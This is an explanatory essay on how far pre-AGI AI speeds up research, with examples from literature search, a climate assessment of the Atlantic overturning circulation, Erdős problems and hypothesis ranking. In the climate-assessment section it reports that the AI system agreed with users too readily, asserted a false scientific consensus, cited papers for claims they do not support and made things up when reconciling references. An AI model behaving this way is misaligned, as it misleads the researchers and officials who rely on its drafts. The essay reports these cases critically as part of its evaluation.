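# How AI Short of AGI Can Speed Up Human Research, and What Limits the Gain

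## What a research multiplier is

A research multiplier is the factor by which artificial intelligence raises the pace or output of research that people still direct. If a laboratory with AI tools finishes in one year work that would otherwise take two, its multiplier is 2. Telescopes, statistics packages and search engines have long helped scientists get more done in an hour. Language models now also help with reading papers, writing code, suggesting hypotheses and proving theorems. The multiplier depends heavily on whether one measures the hours spent on a single task, the months spent on a project, one scientist's yearly output, or the pace of a whole field. For the same tool, these multipliers can differ by a factor of ten or more.

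### Where the idea comes from

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described tracking his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85% of his supposed thinking time went into "getting into a position to think", by hunting for information, plotting graphs and converting data. In one case, he spent several hours on calculations to put six experiments on speech intelligibility onto a common scale, then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He concluded that machines should do the clerical work while people set the goals, formulate the hypotheses and judge the results. One man's diary is thin evidence, as he admitted, but it implies a rough ceiling on the gain. If machines had done the whole 85% instantly, Licklider would have had about 6.7 times as many hours for the remaining 15%.

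Licklider conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, but he expected a "fairly long interim" first, in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do militarily significant thinking by themselves from about 1980, which left perhaps 15 years to use the partnership, though Licklider wrote that "the 15 may be 10 or 500."

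Two years later, in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) set a broader goal. His definition of augmentation includes faster comprehension, faster and better solutions, and solutions to problems that had seemed insoluble. He proposed pursuing the quickest gains first, then using the added effectiveness to pursue the next ones. He wanted to improve computer programming first.

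By the 2020s forecasters wanted to estimate how much AI would speed up research. *Machine Intelligence for Scientific Discovery and Engineering Invention* (Daniels, Toney and colleagues, 2021) offered a first look at how machine learning had begun to accelerate science and engineering. A question on the Effective Altruism Forum that cites this brief is titled *How much will pre-transformative AI speed up R&D?* "Transformative" is an awkward cutoff because, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains, forecasters who use the word define it by large-scale impact and not by what a system can do. A large enough multiplier would therefore make AI transformative by itself, even if the AI's abilities were patchy. A cutoff based on capability avoids this circularity but has other problems.

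### AI short of AGI

Pre-AGI AI is AI that does many research tasks well but cannot do a researcher's whole job in every field. People disagree about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither executive specified a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

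More test results would not settle whether AGI has arrived, because people use the term for different things. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems in ten domains from human psychometrics, and gives 27% to GPT-4 and 57% to GPT-5. Both are now old models, and both had a glaring gap in long-term memory. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework reserves the usual sense of the term for a "Competent" level that no public system had reached by June 2026. But Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI came years ago, when machines acquired language.

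For research, it is more useful to ask which steps of a project still need people, and someone who accepts Brockman's claim can ask that too. Astra is still pre-AGI AI on the definition above, because it works inside software and much biology and chemistry happens at a bench.

### The stages of a research project

Most research projects go through some version of seven stages: reading what others have found, forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment or other test, collecting data, analysing them, checking the result, and writing it up. The order varies, and researchers often return to earlier stages.

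The work within each stage varies enormously. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) treats research as a set of tasks and gives two examples. An economist who wants to use confidential US government records must think of a question, propose the project, get approval from the Census Bureau, gain access to a secure data centre, learn how the databases work, write the statistical code, and pass a disclosure review. A team designing a cancer drug must find a mutation, work out what the affected protein does, look for a compound that disrupts it without too many side effects, and test the compound in cells, animals and people.

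AI can write an economist's code and predict a protein's shape, but the projects also involve waiting for the Census Bureau or waiting to see whether patients get better. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, also describe returns that differ by stage. AI helps strongly with design, through tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and more subtly with generating questions.

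### Four measures of speed

*Task speedup* is how many times faster a person finishes one research task with AI than without it, at equal quality. A developer who halves the time by skipping the documentation has not achieved a speedup of 2. Equal quality is hard to ensure. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, ran a trial in which software developers did some tasks with AI and some without. Some reported that the finished work differed between the two conditions, for instance in how many tests they wrote. Others had trouble reporting their time because they worked on something unrelated while a coding agent (an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps) did the task.

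*Project speedup* is how many times faster a whole project goes from question to result. *Researcher uplift* is the factor by which one researcher's total useful output rises. The *progress multiplier* is how many times faster a field advances than it would without AI.

Suppose a project takes an astronomer 70 weeks: 10 weeks of reading, design and analysis, 52 weeks of waiting for data, and 8 weeks of writing. An AI tool halves the writing time with no loss of quality, so the task speedup is 2. The project now takes 66 weeks, a project speedup of 1.06. But the astronomer works on other projects while waiting for data. Each paper used to take 18 weeks of work and now takes 14, so with enough projects running at once, output can rise by a factor of 18/14, or about 1.29.

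If everyone in the field gets the tool but they all depend on one telescope that was already fully booked, the telescope still produces only as much data as before. One astronomer might have found the extra data by getting more telescope time than the others, but they can't all do that. Papers come out four weeks earlier than they would have, and after that the field moves at its old pace, so its progress multiplier is about 1.

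*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines the progress multiplier for AI research as the number of weeks of work without AI that would bring as much progress as one week with it. Here, "without AI" means without any AI system from after 2024, and computing power is held roughly fixed. A multiplier measured against 2024 chatbots will be smaller than one measured against pen and paper. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that an AI system that made coding about 100 times faster would make progress in AI algorithms only about 5 times faster, since experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to discuss them. They acknowledge that they rely on intuition for this estimate.

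A research multiplier also has to be defined for a specific outcome. Jones allows the outcome to be as narrow as the structure of one protein or as broad as human longevity. AI could multiply progress on protein structures many times over while barely raising life expectancy.

### Speed against value

So far we have assumed that the astronomer does the same tasks as before, only faster. In practice, people change how they spend their time when a kind of work becomes easier. They do more of it, including tasks they had never thought worth the trouble.

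In a note on this problem, METR (2026) separates three quantities. *Uplift on old tasks* is the number of hours a person's pre-AI tasks took before AI, divided by the number they take now. *Uplift on new tasks* is the same ratio for the tasks the person does now that AI is available. *Uplift in value* compares what the person's work is worth before and after AI.

In METR's example, a software engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (packages of code changes submitted for review), each of which takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The old day's work now takes 6 hours, so uplift on old tasks is 8/6, a gain of 33%. If the engineer keeps splitting the day evenly between the two, they now finish four documents and eight pull requests. That would have taken 12 hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 12/8,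 a gain of 50%. The gain in value falls somewhere between these two. If a day's value is the square root of the product of the two counts, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41%.

The spread between the three measures grows as AI improves. In a second example, AI cuts the time a pull request takes from five hours to one, and the gains become 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks.

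The old-task figure is too low because it ignores the benefit of rearranging the day. The new-task figure is too high because it values each extra pull request at the full time it would have taken before AI, which the engineer had been unwilling to spend. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove that the true figure lies between the two for someone who divides time optimally and for whom doubling every output doubles the value. Economists have had the same result for price indices since the 1920s. In practice, people misjudge where AI helps them, and METR warns that this could reverse the order of the two figures.

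The extreme case is what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people take on only because AI has made them so much quicker. Either Cunningham or Whitfill (they do not say which) began building personal apps with a coding agent. Work that would once have taken months now took minutes, which felt like a huge gain. But he had built almost no apps before, which suggests they were never worth much to him.

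A few hours of low-value work that AI makes much faster can badly distort an estimate of overall speedup. METR describes an academic who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The apparent speedup for the whole week is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, although the only added output is a small website. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. On three differently worded questions about the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. These figures are self-reports from a convenience sample, not measurements, and developers in an earlier METR trial had overestimated the effect of AI on their time by 40 percentage points on average. Reported gains in speed did exceed reported gains in value, as the theory predicts, but by less than METR had expected.

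When tasks take less effort, people can also choose better problems to work on. Licklider complained that his choice of what to attempt had depended more on clerical feasibility than on intellectual capability. A scientist who avoided a good question because the data were a mess may now take it up. Task speedup and project speedup measure time, so they miss the benefit of working on a better question. Researcher uplift, as defined above, measures value because it counts useful output.

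### Multiplier or substitute

AI acts as a multiplier when it makes human effort more productive, and as a substitute when it does the work alone. Roughly, H hours of human research with a multiplier m produce m × H, which falls to zero if people stop working. A substitute adds an amount A whether or not people work, for a total of H + A.

The same AI can look like a replacement when one considers a single task and like a multiplier when one considers the researcher's whole output. In Jones's model, machines take over particular tasks completely and people spend their hours on the rest. A program that plots a graph replaces the assistant who used to plot it, which makes the scientist who wanted the graph more productive. Ben Goertzel, a veteran AGI researcher, told Musser that Astra does nothing he could not do himself, but does it faster, and that he gets more done with it. Astra is a multiplier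 for Goertzel even though it did each of those tasks in his place.

An AI system can still be a multiplier when a mathematician poses a problem and receives a finished proof, though this case is harder to tell from substitution because finding the proof used to be most of the job. Suppose she has spent years on a theory, sees that it depends on one unproved lemma, states the lemma, gets the proof that afternoon and builds on it. Without her there would have been no lemma to prove. Licklider quoted Henri Poincaré on this point: "The question is, 'What is the question?'" The AI system is a multiplier here because it lets her judgement go further than it did.

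Now imagine that she types in a famous open problem instead. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to AGI Society, OpenAI reported that an internal model had produced the proposed proof and that Astra had then formalised and checked it. Anyone could have copied the problem from public lists, where it had appeared for decades. Whoever enters such a problem adds next to nothing, and for that problem AI is a substitute for the mathematician. A reasonable test is whether a less skilled person would get a worse result. They would with the lemma, but probably not with the famous problem.

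A person may still have to decide what a proof is good for. Agrawal and colleagues assume that human judgement is indispensable where data are sparse or the context is subtle, but that assumption could fail in some fields well before others.

Substitution also makes researcher uplift a poor measure, because uplift makes little sense when the researcher did almost none of the work. The progress multiplier still works, because it compares a field with AI to the same field without it, regardless of who did the work. METR concedes that even a perfect survey of individual gains would be only a proxy for overall progress, since it would miss research that AI does autonomously and changes in how organisations work.

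### Why forecasters care

If an invention is ten years away at the old pace, a steady progress multiplier of 2 brings it in five years, and a multiplier of 1.1 brings it in about nine. Anyone who predicts when a future vaccine or battery will arrive by extending past trends is assuming a multiplier, usually 1.

Better AI is one of the inventions that would come sooner. Forethought, a research organisation, models the resulting loop, in which better AI supplies more cognitive labour for AI research, which improves the software and makes the AI better again. Engelbart likewise planned to use the first gains to produce the next ones, but in this loop machines do more of the work. METR (2025) notes that in some economic models, automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months, and that other people doubt the effect would be nearly so dramatic.

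## Finding and combining what is already published

Researchers have to learn what others have found before they can add to it. The amount to learn keeps growing, while a career stays about the same length. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, Jones (2008) argues that because people can't inherit expertise as they can machines and money, each generation of inventors must either study for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or master a narrower field and rely on colleagues for the rest. For example, Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor had the idea for the microprocessor but didn't know how to turn it into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and he may have been the only person in the world who did.

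Jones looked for both responses in US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose by 35%, from 1.73 to 2.33, and it increased in all 36 technology categories. The age at which people first patented something rose by about 0.66 years per decade, and inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch fields between patents. Teams were also larger in fields where each patent builds on a bigger tree of earlier patents. Cheaper long-distance collaboration could explain the growth in teams over time, but not this difference between fields. The evidence on age is weaker, because Jones found birth dates for only a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and they were not a random sample.

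Agrawal and colleagues suggest that AI tools already help scientists manage this burden, for example by writing a review of the research on a topic. A review is quicker to read than 80 papers, but the reader still has to absorb it, and becoming an expert still takes time. AI may help more with the other problem with specialisation: hardly anyone reads two distant fields closely enough to notice connections between them. A program can compare the fields even if no single person has mastered both. The information scientist Don Swanson was pursuing this idea in the 1980s, long before language models.

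### Swanson's method

If one group of papers links A to B and another links B to C, together they may imply a link between A and C. That link can go unnoticed for years when the specialists on A and the specialists on C never read each other's work. Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge".

Swanson's first case, published in 1986, concerned Raynaud's disease, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes spasm in the cold. Papers on Raynaud's (C) described patients with thick blood, platelets that clump easily and vessels that constrict too readily. Papers on dietary fish oil (A) reported that it thins the blood, makes platelets less sticky and relaxes the vessels. These blood and vessel effects are the B terms. Nobody had connected the two sets of papers, and Swanson, who was not a physician, proposed that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients.

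*Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* describes the early procedure, which was simple. A researcher searches the titles in MEDLINE, a database of medical papers, for each of the two topics and lists the terms that both sets of titles share. Someone then has to read the papers to see whether the shared terms support an argument. Swanson found other links this way, including one between magnesium and migraine.

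*Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (2025) distinguishes closed discovery, where A and C are fixed and the task is to find the Bs that connect them, from open discovery, which starts with A alone. Open discovery is much harder. If fish oil connects to 100 Bs, and each of those to 100 Cs, there are up to 10,000 chains to check, and most will be trivial or wrong. Even if fish oil does affect platelets, and platelets do matter in Raynaud's, the effect could be too small for any patient to feel.

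Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College tested Swanson's hypothesis on 32 patients in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). Patients took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and the doctors timed how long they could stand cold before an attack began. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31 minutes to 46 after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no underlying disease, five of 11 on fish oil stopped having attacks in the test, against one of nine on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came with another disease did not benefit. These numbers are small. The paper gives a p-value of 0.05 for the difference in attacks among primary patients, but a Fisher exact test on those counts alone gives about 0.16.

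In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge*, Swanson (1989) took the trial as support for his method. That seems fair, because the method had produced an idea worth testing. It is less clear whether fish oil works. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009) covered 20 randomised trials, three of them of essential fatty acids, and found no significant benefit from any nutritional supplement. It also found that most of the trials were of poor quality, so there was still no firm answer 23 years after Swanson's proposal. It is also unclear whether Swanson sped anything up. He did not claim that the Albany doctors got the idea from him, and they gave their own physiological reason for trying fish oil.

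A more basic problem was that the older software relied on standard lists of medical terms, so it worked best in areas those lists covered well, and experts had to filter its output at several stages. Language models depend much less on particular words. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model could match the core concept of a problem even when another discipline described it in different language. In one case, a literature search led from density estimation and convex geometry to multi-objective optimisation. Most of the team worked at OpenAI or with it, and they chose which cases to present, so these examples don't show how often such searches succeed.

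### From search to citation

A current literature system finds papers, reads them, pulls out what is relevant, and writes a synthesis with references. Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026) describe one such system in detail in *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*. They built it on Google's Gemini models to help climate scientists judge the stability of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a set of currents that moves heat across the Atlantic.

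The team first gathered about 1,660 papers on the AMOC and cut them into passages. The system searched these with two methods together. Keyword ranking scores a passage by the words it shares with the query, with rare words counting for more. Dense retrieval turns the query and every passage into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, and picks the passages closest to the query. Users could also add papers through a web search. Some other tools start from a known paper and follow its citations. That works well within a field, but citations alone would never have led from fish oil to Raynaud's, because the two literatures didn't cite each other.

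To choose sources for each section of the report, the system went through the whole collection in batches, replacing earlier picks when it found more relevant ones. Its draft still left out important measurements of heat exchange between air and sea, and of the water itself, which suggest that the circulation has been steadier than scientists used to think. A system that picks papers for their relevance to a draft may favour papers that agree with it.

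Extraction can also spread errors, because a program that reads a paper perfectly still copies the paper's mistakes. In *The Agentification of Scientific Research*, Qi (2026), a physicist at Stanford, says that papers usually leave out the failed attempts and practical tricks behind a result. A newcomer who has read everything may therefore still repeat a failure that other laboratories never published. Searching published papers cannot recover this know-how, but Qi hopes that AI systems working inside laboratories will eventually record it.

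The climate AI system had more trouble combining findings than summarizing them. Users reported that it struggled to combine numerical ranges from several papers. People find this hard too, because two estimates of how much a current has weakened may cover different decades or start from different baselines. The system also understated disagreements. It wrote in its draft that there was "full scientific consensus" that the AMOC was weakening, and the scientists removed that claim.

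The system wrote the text of a section first, then found sources for it and revised the text to add references. This order makes it easy to cite a real paper for a sentence it doesn't support, an error that is harder to catch than an invented reference because the paper exists. Buck and colleagues also saw the model make things up when it had to reconcile reference numbers.

Researchers could check less of an AI tool's output if they could tell which sentences were unreliable. For *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam and Choi (2026) watched 15 researchers, most of them doctoral students, think aloud while using two commercial tools, Elicit and Research Rabbit. The output sounded confident throughout, so participants had trouble telling which parts most needed checking. They also had trouble tracing claims to their sources. Gautam and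 Choi concluded that such tools often add mental effort instead of reducing it, but they did not measure how often the tools were right.

### Thirteen climate scientists and one report

The AMOC study compares an AI draft with expert judgement more directly, because the experts rewrote the draft. Buck and colleagues chose a subject they call "verification-poor", because scientists can't test a prediction about the Atlantic by experiment, as a chemist can by running a reaction. They have to weigh conflicting observations, indirect records and models, and agree on what the evidence supports.

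Thirteen climate scientists, many with experience leading reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, worked with the system for five weeks in November and December 2025. Only a minority had published on the AMOC itself. The system proposed an outline, which the scientists rewrote. It then expanded their outline into draft sections, which they edited in groups. Finally, it merged the sections for a last check. The finished report was about 8,000 words long and took 104 versions and 46.5 logged person-hours.

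All 13 scientists thought they had worked at least twice as fast as they would have without AI. Seven put the speedup at 2 to 3 times, one at 4 to 6, one at 7 to 10, and four at more than 10. They also estimated that a comparable task would normally take between 100 and somewhat over 200 hours. Dividing those estimates by 46.5 hours gives a speedup of about 2 to 4, whereas a speedup of 10 would require a normal time of 465 hours. The paper calls the two sets of answers consistent, but the hour estimates fit the seven answers of 2 to 3 times much better than the four answers of more than 10.

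Even the lower range is a guess. No second group wrote the report without AI, and all 13 scientists are co-authors of the study, along with staff of Google DeepMind. The study counted only the time people were logged in, so it missed proofreading done elsewhere, and the team had collected the papers beforehand. METR found that software developers badly overestimated their own gains from AI, and climate scientists may do the same. A task speedup also requires equal quality, which nobody established. Eight of the 13 scientists were satisfied with the report, three were neutral and two thought it needed more work.

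To see how much of the text was the scientists' own, Buck and colleagues compared the 131 sentences of the AI draft with the 288 sentences of the final report. About 94% of the draft sentences had a counterpart in the final report, and 58.3% of the final sentences had none in the draft. They interpret this to mean that the AI draft survived almost intact and that the experts supplied most of the report.

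Both readings are too simple. A match required only a shared theme, so a sentence could count as retained even if its recommendation had changed. One draft sentence recommended refining certain statistical early-warning signals, while its match in the final report recommended moving beyond purely statistical signals because they are prone to false alarms. A sentence with no match in the first draft was also not necessarily written by a human, since AI generated about 80% of revisions, usually at a scientist's request. Gemini estimated that AI supplied about a quarter of the content of the revisions, but nobody could easily check that estimate.

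The corrections are more informative than the percentages. Besides removing the false consensus, the scientists lowered the confidence level from "medium" to "low" for the claim that human activity had caused the weakening. Someone who used the AI draft to brief a minister would have got both points wrong, with no sign of a problem in the draft's tone.

Nobody in the group fully trusted the system; nine trusted it partly and four not at all. Eight had noticed it agreeing with users too readily, but eight also said it lowered their mental burden, the opposite of what Gautam and Choi concluded. The findings may differ because the climate scientists had done many assessments before and knew what a good one looks like, whereas the doctoral students were still getting to know a literature. If so, reading tools help least where the burden of knowledge is heaviest.

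### Forgotten solutions to Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in more than 1,000 papers and in letters to colleagues. The mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website in 2023, partly because he had trouble keeping track of which ones people had solved, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

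On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia, typed one of the site's open problems into ChatGPT and got back a reference to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then found published solutions to nine more. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports, and Weil deleted the post.

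This was retrieval, because somebody had already proved and published each result. Swanson's conclusion, by contrast, appeared in no paper on fish oil or on Raynaud's, so even a person who had read them all would have had to infer it. Some cases fall in between. A general theorem may settle an Erdős question that the theorem's author had never heard of. Finding that answer is closer to Swanson's work than to lookup, because somebody has to understand both the theorem and the question well enough to see the connection.

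For someone who needs an answer, finding it in the literature can be as useful as discovering it. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of Erdős Problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from an AI model. They believed it was the first Erdős problem that AI had solved alone. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in 1977. Problem 397 had also been published before. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), it appeared in 2012 on a Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. In both cases, a good search would have made a new proof unnecessary.

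When a model produces a proof, it can be hard to know whether it reasoned its way there or partly recalled an old paper from its training data. Researchers can control for this with recent results, but not with a question from 1960. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave GPT-5 the first version of a paper that was too new to be in its training data and asked it to improve the main theorem. The paper's second version already contained the best possible result. GPT-5 got about halfway from the first result to the best possible one, using a different argument, and Bubeck checked its reasoning to make sure it had not searched the web.

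For an old question, the best evidence that a solution is new is a thorough search that finds no earlier one. Barreto and Price's next success was Problem 728. In January 2026, a forum user called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched for one to this problem and found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) therefore treats the solution as new, while conceding that nobody can prove that no earlier one exists.

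Larger counts suggest how common each outcome is. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind ran Gemini on 700 problems from Bloom's list. Quanta Magazine reports that this produced four new solutions and found nine forgotten ones. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts five new and eight old. It also warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include both proofs and references to earlier work, and the 700 problems were classed as "open" based on the website's labels.

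*From Solvers to Research* also reports figures from a public register of AI work on Erdős problems. By June 2026, the register listed 77 problems under literature search and 81 on which AI had worked essentially alone. For 24 of those 81, or about three in ten, someone later found comparable earlier work in print. No comparable earlier work had been found for the other 57, so the share with a precedent can only rise as people keep looking.

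On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture, so there was no forgotten proof for the model to retrieve. The construction used algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the question. As in Swanson's work, the tool was in one literature and the problem in another. But nine leading mathematicians could read the argument and vouch for it in a companion paper published the same day, whereas fish oil had to be tested in patients, and the trials gave no clear verdict.

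## Inductive reasoning: proposing and ranking hypotheses

A literature search can turn up a possible link, such as the one between fish oil and Raynaud's disease. A researcher then has to decide whether the link is likely enough to justify a trial, and can't do that by logic alone.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

*Deduction* works out what must be true if the premises are true. If cold narrows the blood vessels of everyone with Raynaud's, and Anna has Raynaud's, then cold narrows Anna's blood vessels. *Induction* goes from particular cases to a general rule. A doctor who has seen 30 patients have attacks in the cold concludes that cold brings on attacks. *Abduction*, or inference to the best explanation, goes from a puzzling fact to something that would explain it. When a patient has attacks in a warm factory, the doctor may guess that the patient's vibrating drill has damaged the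 vessels.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce held that only abduction, or guessing at explanations, introduces new ideas. Deduction then works out what an idea implies, and induction tests it against experience. Agrawal and colleagues contrast this with Francis Bacon's view, in which induction comes first and discoveries come from observing without a theory in mind. Inductive reasoning in the broad sense covers both abduction and generalising from cases, since either can lead to a false conclusion even when every observation is correct.

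Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a person's confidence in a hypothesis:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is the hypothesis and E is the evidence. P(H), the *prior*, is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence came in, and P(H | E) is its probability afterwards. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is its overall probability. A hypothesis gains credibility when it makes the evidence more probable than it would otherwise have been. When we compare two hypotheses, P(E) cancels out, so the odds between them after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of their P(E | H) values.

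At least two rules produce the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. The obvious one is doubling, which makes the next number 32. The other gives the largest number of regions you can get by marking points on a circle and joining every pair with a straight line, starting with one point. With six points, the answer is 31. Both rules predict the first five numbers, so the evidence leaves the odds between them unchanged. For any sixth number, some polynomial fits all six. A preference for doubling must therefore come from something other than the sequence, perhaps a general liking for simple rules or the knowledge that the numbers count dividing cells. A sixth observation would distinguish between doubling and the circle rule, though in real research choosing the most informative test is itself a problem.

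### The propose-and-test loop

A computer can partly make up for weak guesses by making many of them. In a propose-and-test loop, a model suggests several rules, a program or an experiment scores each one, and the model uses the scores to revise the best rules and suggest others. The cycle repeats until the scores stop improving or the budget runs out.

*Equation discovery*, also called symbolic regression, used this kind of loop before language models existed. A program builds formulas from variables and arithmetic operations, measures how badly each one fits the data, and alters those that fit best. Given the planets' distances from the Sun and the lengths of their years, such a program can arrive at Kepler's third law, that the square of the year is proportional to the cube of the distance. Adding terms can always improve the fit a little, so these programs usually penalise length, which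 acts as a prior in favour of shorter formulas. This penalty would favour doubling over the circle rule, whose formula is (n⁴ − 6n³ + 23n² − 18n + 24)/24, so the program would choose the wrong rule if the numbers had come from circles.

Language models can propose hypotheses in words, and they start with some knowledge of the subject. *Unifying AI-assisted scientific discovery around exploration, hypothesis generation, and testing* sorts such systems by whether they draw on the model's own knowledge, on published papers, on data, or on several agents with different jobs. In one system, AstroAgents, an agent looks for patterns in the data, a planner divides the data among several "scientist" agents, and another agent then merges their hypotheses and removes duplicates.

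AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for programs. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores the new versions, and the best ones become the starting points for the next round. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with the 49 needed when applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice.

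*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) associates this kind of evolutionary search with coding and mathematics, where a computer can check each attempt. According to Agrawal and colleagues, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, looks for problems with more combinations than anyone could try, a clear objective, and enough real or simulated data. Matrix multiplication fits this description well. Finding a treatment for Raynaud's also has a fairly clear objective, but the Albany trial needed 32 patients and several weeks to test a single idea.

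A program can also find a pattern that nobody can put into words. Agrawal and colleagues describe a study by Ludwig and Mullainathan of how judges decide whether to detain defendants before trial. A defendant's appearance predicted the decision well, but it was unclear which features mattered. An algorithm therefore altered mug shots to raise the predicted chance of release. People who compared the two versions of each face noticed that the altered one looked better groomed and fuller. Few people would have spotted the fullness by looking through ordinary mug shots. People had turned the algorithm's pattern into a hypothesis, but somebody still had to test whether a fuller face makes judges more lenient.

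### More ideas or better ones

Suppose a laboratory can test 50 ideas a year. Its tests detect 80% of true effects (their power) and pass 5% of false ideas (their false-positive rate). The laboratory's hit rate, the fraction of tested ideas that are true, is 2%.

On average, one of the 50 ideas is true, and the laboratory finds 0.8 true effects a year. About 2.45 of the 49 false ideas also pass the test, so only about 25% of the positive results are true.

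Now suppose an AI tool supplies 500 ideas a year instead of 50. If the new ideas are no better than the old ones and nobody can tell the good from the bad, the laboratory still tests 50 ideas, one of them true, and the other 450 join a backlog. If the AI ideas are slightly worse than the laboratory's own, choosing at random from the mixture lowers the hit rate.

Better ranking does help. Suppose the tool can sort the ideas well enough that 6% of those the laboratory tests are true:

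| | 2% hit rate | 6% hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| True ideas among the 50 tested | 1 | 3 |
| True effects found | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| False positives | 2.45 | 2.35 |
| Share of positive results that are true | 25% | 51% |

Bayes' rule gives the same shares. A positive result is 80% likely for a true idea and 5% likely for a false one, so it multiplies the odds that the idea is true by 16. At a 2% hit rate, odds of 1 to 49 become 16 to 49. At 6%, odds of 3 to 47 become 48 to 47.

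Even an imperfect ranking can help. Suppose a laboratory can test 50 of 500 ideas, and ten of the 500 are true. A random 50 would include one true idea on average, so a ranking that puts three in its top 50 triples the number of true ideas tested. With only 50 ideas to start with, the laboratory would test them all and the ranking would make no difference. Extra ideas and better ranking are therefore much more useful together than separately.

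Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, argues that coming up with hypotheses rarely holds up a project. If reading and hypothesis generation take 5% of a project's time, doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. This argument is right about the time saved on thinking, but it omits the laboratory time that better hypotheses save. Tripling the hit rate triples the number of true effects found in the same 50 tests, even if the hypotheses took little time to produce.

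So far, AI has done more to increase the supply of ideas than to make them easier to rank. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies how to validate AI-generated ideas as the biggest question facing science funders and policymakers. One cheap way to rank ideas is to have a language model judge them, but *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research showing that how well models judge varies widely between tasks. When language models review papers, they also focus on technical validity and give less attention to novelty than expert reviewers do. Simulated experiments may be a firmer basis for ranking, and the MOOSE-Chem systems use them to rank chemical hypotheses, according to *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation*. Most laboratories would ask experts instead, and Si and colleagues have tested how well that works.

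### What happened to 43 research ideas

Si and colleagues (2024) collected research ideas from 49 specialists in natural language processing and had an AI agent propose ideas on the same seven topics. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent retrieved relevant papers, wrote 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates, and ranked the rest in a Swiss-system tournament, which pairs ideas that have similar records so far. The 79 expert reviewers, who did not know which ideas came from the agent, rated its ideas significantly more novel than the human ones.

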